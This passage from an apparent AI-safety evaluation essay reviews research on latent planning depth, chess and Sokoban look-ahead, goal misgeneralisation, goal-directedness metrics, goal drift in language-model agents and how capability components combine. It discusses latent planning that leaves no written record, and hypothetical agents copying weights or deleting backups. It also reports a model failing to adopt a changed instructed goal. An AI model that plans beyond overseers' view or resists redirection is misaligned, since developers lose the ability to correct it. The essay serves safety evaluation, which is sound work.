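Xu and colleagues' small transformer stopped at three steps, but a network of similar size can search much further when trained on a different mix of problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer networks on 883 million random graphs. When all depths from 1 to 20 were equally common in training, the network almost always found the right next node at each depth, without writing anything out. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two steps away, did badly at five steps.

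Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to an "implicit curriculum". Saparov and colleagues didn't order their problems from easy to hard, but their training data always included easy ones. A network can use these to learn a single step, then repeat it. In Xu and colleagues' setup, a network gets no credit until it gets the whole chain right.

Saparov and colleagues also worked out how their networks search. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets into larger ones. This is the doubling described earlier, though the networks didn't always merge the largest sets available. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. Graph size was the main obstacle. As graphs grew, almost no training runs succeeded, even with larger networks. Writing out the steps made the task easier to learn, but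 the networks still did poorly on larger graphs.

That last result limits what the success with twenty written steps shows. On a star graph, a model that works backward from the target never has to choose between routes, because each node leads back to only one other, so strictly speaking it isn't searching. On a general graph, a model can take a wrong turn and then has to recover. Star graphs measure how long a chain of inferences a model can follow, and that ability is necessary but not sufficient for deep search.

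A single model can therefore have several depths, as Qwen3-32B does on star graphs.

| Conditions for Qwen3-32B | Depth |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt only, with or without examples | 4 |
| Fine-tuned and tested on graphs of the same depth | 5 |
| Fine-tuned on five steps, tested on deeper graphs | 8 |
| Trained to write out the path | at least 20 |

A component bound has to use the highest figure that applies to the system in use. If the system can write out its reasoning, a latent depth of five is almost no evidence of whether it can plan. The figure is relevant to whether the system can plan without leaving a written record. Xu and colleagues use it this way, arguing that models that can't plan deeply in their activations will have to write their plans down, where a human or another program can read them.

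This seems right for the models they tested, but whether it holds for future models depends on how developers train them. Saparov and colleagues' result shows that a short latent depth isn't a limit of the architecture, so a developer could increase the depth, perhaps by accident, with training data that mix shallow and deep problems. The figures also apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes a long text makes a new pass for every token and could in principle continue a plan across several passes. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and its score doesn't bound what later models can do.

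### Planning a word in advance

A language model that answers in ordinary prose might plan which words to use. Earlier studies often credited a model with such planning if a probe could predict its later words from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model which always wrote the same word would meet this standard. They require an internal representation of a future word to satisfy two causal conditions:

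1. It causes the model to write that word later. They call this forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

For example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "The capital of Texas". This doesn't make it a backward planner, because it would output "is" next whether or not it represented "Austin".

One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The others did better as their size increased, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. In a similar task with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could work out the right number but still wrote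 phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a mechanism using transcoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed to write "an" sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features had no such effect. Testing only outputs would not have revealed that the weaker models already had part of the mechanism, or that someone with access to their activations could strengthen it.

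The planned word comes almost immediately after the article, so this planning is very short-range. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, because the writer should have the second line's last word in mind from the start. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme for about 60% of first lines. To test when it chose the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The model seemed to write most of the line without a plan, then look back at the rhyme near the end.

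In a few exceptions, a feature for the last word was active early enough to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found stronger evidence of planning in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which selected "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and built the line around that word. None of these distances can be compared with the star-graph figures, because a rhyme eight words away may take a single decision, while eight steps on a graph take eight inferences that depend on each other.

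### Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't, since these are more likely to need look-ahead. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

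The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers slightly altered each position, recorded the activations, and copied them into the run on the original position one square at a time. Doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. The researchers also found a component that passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 18%. A probe could read the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

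So the third move influences the first. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which it would have to do for this to count as search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked at puzzles where the network had no clear preference between two first moves. Disturbing the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compares the two.

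Cruz also traced the influence to the fifth and seventh moves. It weakened with distance, and the seventh move seems close to the limit. It also varied by puzzle type: the fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent's reply before it landed on the same square as the player's third move, but hardly at all when the fifth move itself landed on the same square as that reply. So the network's search depth could be three, five or seven moves, depending on the position and on how small an effect counts. Cruz concedes that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

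The network can also find the right move by look-ahead and then choose a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' methods showed the usual signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace it with a safer move. Changing the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats let the network solve 71.7% of these puzzles. The same change made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, though on a general set of 10,000 it gained 519 and lost 129. A bound on the network's search based on its moves would therefore have been too low, and a fairly simple intervention would have made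 the network exceed it.

Evidence of full search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error without a built-in planner. Probes could read from its activations where it was going to push the boxes, and when the researchers edited these activations, the agent followed the new plan. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the same type of network. The network extends routes forwards and backwards across the board, and the strength of the activations determines which competing route survives. It therefore generates alternatives and compares them, as search requires. Arghal and colleagues did not run a causal test like Bush's on the plan they decoded from GPT-OSS-20B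 on the grid.

### Depth estimated from human play

Psychologists have to estimate planning depth from behaviour because they can't edit a chess player's activations. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) had people play four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board. They wrote a program that scores positions by simple patterns, follows the most promising lines of play and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They fitted the program to each person's moves and used the length of the lines it considered as an estimate of that person's planning depth. Experienced players planned further ahead than beginners.

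This estimate is a typical depth over many positions, whereas Xu and colleagues look for the greatest depth at which a model does better than chance. The estimate also depends on the player searching roughly as the program does. If a player recognises a pattern that wins five moves later, and the program doesn't include that pattern, the estimated depth may be five moves even if the player didn't look that far ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked their program against response times and eye movements, which makes this less of a concern for people. An evaluator could fit the same kind of program to a language model's moves, but would need another check, such as editing activations, to show that the model isn't simply recognising patterns that the program lacks.

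### Two good steps or ten bad ones

If evaluators use planning depth to identify weak systems, the measure should let them rank a system that plans two steps well against one that plans ten steps badly. Suppose system A plans two steps ahead without error but no further. System B plans ten steps ahead but has a 20% chance at each step of losing track of its plan, after which it guesses. System B's skill at depth d is 0.8^d, which is 0.64 at two steps and 0.11 at ten.

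On star graphs with two branches, A would have a depth of two. With 100 test graphs, B would most likely have a depth of three, because its skill of 0.41 at four steps is just below the pass mark of 0.44. With 2,048 graphs, the pass mark falls to about 0.09 and B's depth rises to ten. Testing on more graphs would therefore most likely increase B's measured lead over A from one step to eight, with no change in either system.

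Which system is more capable depends on the task.

| Task | A succeeds | B succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 choices in a row, each between two options and needing two steps of foresight | 100% | 2% |
| One choice between ten options, needing ten steps of foresight | 10% | 20% |

In the upper task, B gets each choice right 82% of the time, and a single mistake makes it fail. Many long projects are like this, and a threshold that treats any system with a depth below five as too weak to matter would let A through. In the lower task, A can only guess. The gap between A and B becomes much larger if A instead always chooses whatever looks best after two steps. In a deep U-shaped pocket, A would then stay stuck however often it tried, while B would get out after a few attempts.

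A bound should therefore state skill at each depth rather than a single maximum. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 has an average skill of 0.99 at three and four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. An evaluator can compare this curve with what a particular harm requires, including how many choices it involves, how deep they are and whether the system can try again. The curve doesn't show whether skill falls because of poor search or a poor world model. If the world model is the cause, improving it would deepen the system's planning without any change to its search.

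## Goals: testing whether a goal survives changed circumstances

An agent that predicts accurately and plans far ahead still needs a goal to choose between its plans. An evaluator who claims that a model's goal representation is too weak to matter therefore has to measure how firmly the model pursues an outcome. One candidate measure is counterfactual goal robustness, the degree to which a system keeps pursuing the same outcome when circumstances change and the usual cues no longer accompany it.

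No standard metric goes by this name, and Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar term, "counterfactual consistency", for a test of a model that observes an agent and infers its goal. The researchers edit the desires or beliefs that the model has inferred, then check whether the goal it now predicts matches the one that a simulated agent with the edited desires or beliefs would pursue. This tests how well one system infers another's goal, whereas a component bound concerns a system's own goal.

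### Scoring an agent trained to fetch a coin

The definition suggests a test in which the evaluator picks an outcome, builds situations where the cues that usually lead to it lead elsewhere, and counts how often the agent pursues the outcome instead of following the cues.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the outcome (getting the coin) always coincided with the cue (the end of the level). They then separated the two by placing the coin randomly in 50,000 new levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of these levels.

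This looks like a moderately robust goal until one compares it with an agent that has none. A program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because it often ran into the coin on the way. A better score corrects for such accidents:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{f - b}{c - b}$$

Here f is the share of test levels in which the agent gets the coin. The baseline b is the same share for an equally skilled agent that ignores the coin, and the ceiling c is the share for one that pursues only the coin.

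With b at 55.50% and c at 100%, the robustness is 0.08. But c should be lower, because even an agent that pursues only the coin will sometimes die on the way. Armstrong and colleagues trained a second agent with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. This agent explored some of the new levels without reward and produced two guesses about its goal, from which a human could pick the right one. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. If it was no more skilled than the first agent, c is at least 71.70%, and the first agent's robustness is at most 0.22.

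The baseline, b, is uncertain too. The program that always moved right didn't dodge monsters, so the trained agent's 3.63-point lead may come entirely from dodging them. The lead is clearly real, since the sampling error in the agent's score over 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points, but it isn't evidence of a goal unless b comes from an agent with the same skills. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had used a baseline closer to that, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. The trained agent in that paper missed the coin less often than this policy did, so the coin may have had some influence.

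### A weak goal or a strong goal of another kind

In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. The agent still behaved as though it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

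They also made the wall at the end permeable to test whether the agent had instead learned to move right or to reach the wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. Its robustness is therefore close to 1 for moving right, close to 0 for reaching the wall, and low for getting the coin. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin didn't noticeably change them. So this part and the part that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

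Moving right may not require a goal representation, since a habit of pressing "right" and jumping over obstacles would look much the same. Langosco and colleagues found better evidence in mazes. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The route to the corner is different in every maze and often leads away from it at first, so a fixed habit of moving up and right would not have been enough to get there.

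Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that captures this difference. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the system pursues some goal R, averaged over all candidate goals. The second is the probability of the path if the system is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule and has no goal. The η terms are the prior weights of the goals and devices. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward in the new circumstances but the first explanation fits better than the second. On a small grid, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 both for a system that walked to the goal's old position and for one that found the goal wherever it was. It was only 0.07 for a system that had memorised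 one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

A system can therefore show low robustness for the intended outcome and still have a strong goal. To set a component bound, the evaluator has to test every outcome the system might pursue, or at least every one that could lead to the harm in question. Langosco and colleagues could list all possible goals because each was a cell on the grid, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

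A learned goal can also depend on small details of training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent much more likely to pursue the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere. The cheese agent, by contrast, kept preferring the corner until training spread the cheese over quite a large region.

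A goal can also come from a step that was only a means to an end in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. GPT-OSS-20B made a similar mistake when it took detours for a useless key, though it had learned its goal in a very different way.

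#### Changing the goal from inside

Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for the goal representation inside a maze agent of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found channels, groups of activations laid out like a picture of the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By editing these channels, or copying them from a run where the cheese was elsewhere, they could send the agent to a place with no cheese. This is the causal evidence that the definition of a goal representation requires, because the activations specify a place and changing them changes where the agent goes.

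The control was partial. When the researchers copied the channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training. The simplest explanation is that the agent had two goals and defaulted to the old corner when the signal for the cheese was unfamiliar. A single robustness score would average over the two goals.

These agents were small networks, each trained on one game, so they show how measuring goals can go wrong but not how firmly current language models pursue their goals.

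### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. They call it maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A goal here is a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. For every level of success that is possible at U, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, compared with guessing:

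$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the agent's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the predicted policies. The sum is over the agent's decisions D, each with |D| options, and pa_D is the information the decision depends on.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese and chooses the correct side 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also chooses the correct side 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

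The score increases with the number of decisions. An agent that makes 20 moves with four options each can score up to 20 log 4, or about 28, so anyone setting a threshold would have to state the length of the task. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested an optimal policy for each of several sizes of goal region on a small grid with a cliff. Larger regions gave lower scores, because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

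MEG is hard to use for testing whether a goal survives changed circumstances. On the coin agent's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end predict the same moves, so both goals get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can change with circumstances and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

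A low score doesn't prove that a goal is weak, either. The score may be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable the agent cares about. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm searches a large class of utility functions and may miss the best one, so its result is a lower bound. Conversely, if the class of goals is broad enough, any system that always responds the same way counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. Scoring a language model by the text it outputs would therefore reveal very little.

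### Separating goals from ability

A mouse may miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell, not because it has a weak goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this confusion. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

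$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R is the agent's return, or total reward. The baseline π₀ acts at random, and the maximum is taken over policies π_c with the same relevant abilities c as the agent. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are limited. The formula has the same form as the robustness score for the coin agent, but the test doesn't separate the outcome from its cues.

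The table compares the two formal measures for three mice. For the last column, the evaluator tests each mouse's nose separately.

| Mouse | Finds the cheese | MEG | GD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Has a perfect nose but follows it only 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Has a perfect nose and always goes the other way | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

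MEG can't distinguish the first two mice if the evaluator records only the position of the cheese and the mouse's choice. If the evaluator also records what each mouse smells, the first mouse's score rises to 0.69, because it always does the best it can with that information. This corrects for faulty senses but not for poor search, so a mouse that sees the whole maze but can't work out the route will still get a low MEG. The third mouse gets the maximum score because MEG has no sign, which means that consistently avoiding the cheese scores as high as consistently reaching it.

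#### Eight models and some blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on tasks with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, and each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Gathering | measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | estimating heights |
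| Cognitive Effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | the above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | do all of this without being told the heights | all of the above |

To find out how well a model could do at Information Gathering, the researchers first asked it only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of this size and always picked the two blocks it estimated were tallest.

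With four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. That is 1.2 cm above the random average, out of the 1.8 cm its skill allows, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model whose measuring skill allows only 16.2 cm would score 1 with towers of the same height.

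Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on Information Gathering and the combined task was so small that Everitt and colleagues couldn't be sure it was real. The other models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

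Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this shortfall, because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the only task, but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute. Longer prompts don't explain most of it either, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

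The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the models and not just the tasks. But the measure assumes that a short task needs less motivation than a long one. A model that makes equally little effort on both would score 1, because the evaluator would mistake its lack of effort for lack of ability. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times, so a low score may come from a competing goal. Two of these models were close to the top of the scale in spring 2025, so the tasks are probably too easy to tell current models apart.

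### Goal drift in language models

The block tasks are short, while many harms would require an agent to keep its goal through a long one. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, told it to pursue either profit or low emissions, and messages during the simulation pushed it towards the other goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. The length of the text alone did not explain the drift, which the paper attributes mainly to pattern-matching, where a model continues the kind of behaviour it sees earlier in the text.

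Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift at each step as

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in right stocks} - \text{money in wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}$$

When the agent has invested its whole budget, drift is the share of that budget in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for the environment, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift.

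These models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The instructions still said to pursue profit, but the earlier actions on record went against that goal. This is close to a test of counterfactual robustness, because it separates the goal from a cue that usually agrees with it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. In a harder version, where the goal switched from emissions to profit after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited.

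An evaluator who had run only the first test would have concluded that all the newer models had robust goals. The result also depends on the setting. When the task was to order patients in an emergency room, with insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Unclear instructions can also cause behavior that looks like drift. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when the prompt explicitly said that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal.

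Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models state consistent preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices fitted a single ranking fairly well, and better in larger models, which makes it harder to claim that large models have no stable preferences. But consistent answers are weak evidence that a model will pursue a goal robustly when it acts. Choosing between two described outcomes takes one step and no effort, and the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini could often state the right goal without pursuing it.

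### What behaviour can reveal

Alexis Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved limits on what an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues, these limits come from differences between the agent's world model and the real environment, and from circumstances unlike those the observer has seen the agent in. For example, the coin agent may walk past the coin because it doesn't care about coins, or because it doesn't recognise one away from the end wall. In the second case, the problem is in its world model, and a little training on what coins look like could restore the goal.

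One reply is that evaluators can change an agent's environment as well as watch its behaviour. With the permeable wall, they could tell apart two goals that they could not have distinguished by watching ordinary levels. According to Arghal and colleagues, an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

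Arghal and colleagues judge the model's moves by the map decoded from its activations. But GPT-OSS-20B's moves fitted the true grid better than they fitted that map, so we can't yet use the map to tell whether a bad move came from a weak goal.

To set a safety bound, the evaluator doesn't need to know the system's true goal. Several goals may be compatible with everything the system has done, and if none of them would lead to the harm, it doesn't matter which is right. But Bellot and colleagues' result also limits this argument, because the circumstances that make a serious harm possible are likely to differ from the test circumstances, and goals that fit the system's past behaviour may lead to different behaviour there.

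In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard question whether there is an objective fact to measure. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are underspecified or coarse, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the problem with coarse goals. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether it kept its goal depends on whether the observer describes the goal as something yellow or as a line, and nothing in its training determines which description is right.

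Once the evaluator has fixed an outcome and a set of circumstances, how often the agent brings about that outcome is a fact that doesn't depend on the observer's interpretation. The evaluator still has to choose which outcomes to test, but specifying a harm narrows that choice considerably. If the harm is that a system copies its weights to another server, the evaluator can test for that outcome without deciding what the system ultimately wants. Low scores on a list of outcomes, however, don't show that the system has no strong goal outside the list.

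### Why a low score is ambiguous for safety

Even if we could measure perfectly that a system's goal has low robustness, we would not know whether this makes the system safer. Suppose an agent has a harmful goal and a 2% chance at each step of dropping it for good. It will still have the goal after 100 steps only 13% of the time, so a 100-step plan will usually fail. Menon and colleagues similarly write that current models' inability to stick to goals over long contexts limits the risk of deception and manipulation. They add that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct. These effects are the main reason to hope that a bound on goal robustness would indicate how dangerous a system is, and some researchers have proposed limiting how long a system's goals can persist.

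Suppose an agent starts with a harmless goal and has a 1% chance at each step of adopting a harmful one from something it reads. After 100 steps, the chance that it has done so at least once is 63%. A harmful act such as deleting a company's backups may take only one step, so the agent could do it even if it held the harmful goal only briefly. This agent would be safer with a more robust goal. An outsider could also exploit its instability by using a prompt to replace its goal.

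A model may drift easily from its instructions and still resist correction, so how easily it drifts doesn't distinguish the two cases. In another test by Menon and colleagues, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B, which had readily picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift, consistently failed to adopt the new goal. It may have been continuing the pattern of earlier actions in both tests. A low score for keeping an instructed goal therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer could redirect the model.

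## How one component makes up for another

Premise (2) of the safety argument sets a separate minimum strength for the world model, the goal representation and search. An evaluator who shows that one of them is below its minimum can ignore the other two. Ignoring them is valid only if strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another. Whether it can depends on how the three combine.

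### Three ways the strengths could combine

Suppose we could put all three strengths on a common scale, where 1 is the level of a skilled human and there is no upper limit. Call them W for the world model, G for the goal and S for search. Here are three simple forms that overall ability A could take:

$$A = \min(W, G, S) \qquad A = W \times G \times S \qquad A = \frac{W + G + S}{3}$$

Under the minimum, a model's ability equals the strength of its weakest component. Under the product, each component multiplies the effect of the others. Under the average, a gain in one component makes up for an equal loss in another. The strengths in this table are invented for illustration, and causing the harm in question requires an ability of at least 1.

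| System | W | G | S | Minimum | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

All three systems satisfy a component bound of 0.5 on search. Under the minimum, this bound keeps every system below the danger threshold, whatever its other strengths. Under the product, Q is dangerous because its world model more than makes up for its poor search. The safe limit on search is 1/(WG), so when G is 1, the limit falls from 1 to 1/3 as the world model improves from 1 to 3. Only a system with no search, like R, is safe for every W and G. Under the average, even R is dangerous, because its other components make up for its lack of search.

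A fixed bound would be sound if no strength could exceed 1, for instance if each were the probability that a component did its job, because the product could then never exceed the weakest component. More generally, a bound on search can work if the evaluator also bounds the other two strengths. But the evaluator then has to measure all three components, and the argument was attractive because measuring one was supposed to be enough.

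### When more search makes things worse

Search can't always make up for an inaccurate world model, and too much of it can do harm. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from data how their environment responds to each action, then plan as if the estimates were correct. The discount γ on later rewards controls how far ahead such an agent plans, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

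In experiments with random environments, success depended on rewards over a horizon of about 100 steps, and a planning horizon of 100 would work best if the agent's model were exact. When the agent had only a few samples of each action's results, a shorter horizon gave better results in the real environment. The best horizon became longer as the number of samples per action in each state rose from 2 to 20.

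Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. An agent that considers only the immediate reward has one best policy, whatever its model predicts about later states. As the horizon lengthens, more policies become optimal under some possible model. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and for a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be optimal. An agent with little data is then likely to pick a policy that looks best only because of errors in its model.

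They also prove a bound on the loss. If H is the planning horizon and H* is the task's own horizon, one can write it as

$$\text{loss} \le R_{\max}\left[(H^* - H) + 2H^2\sqrt{\frac{L}{2n}}\right]$$

R_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of samples for each action in each state, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that could be optimal at that horizon. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, and the second is the loss from relying on a flawed model. Doubling the best horizon would take four times as much data if L were constant, and it takes more because L grows. The bound is very loose, though. For ten states, two actions and 20 samples, minimizing it would mean no look-ahead at all. It therefore explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

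*HaM-World* (2026) found the same pattern with learned models of simulated machines. It varied only the planning horizon and kept the model's weights fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual setting of 6. The search may have caused some of this drop, because a planner that samples a fixed number of plans covers long plans less thoroughly than short ones.

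The best planning horizon can also differ between parts of the same environment. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), agents estimated how quickly their model's errors accumulated around each state and planned fewer steps ahead where the errors were large, which made their learning more efficient. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that even with an accurate model, the loss from planning too few steps ahead depends on the structure of the task.

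None of the three forms fits these results. Under the minimum, extra search has no effect when the world model is the weakest component, but here it lowers performance. An evaluator who has found a very poor world model can therefore rely on that finding, since a faster planner won't make up for it. A bound on search gives less assurance. An agent may plan only three steps ahead because its model is unreliable beyond that, and a better model would make deeper plans worthwhile.

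### Training in place of search

Board games give the clearest evidence that one component can replace another, because researchers can vary search without changing anything else. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, in which a tree search guided by the network picks moves and the network learns to imitate them. He then had the trained networks play using searches that examined between 1 and 512 positions.

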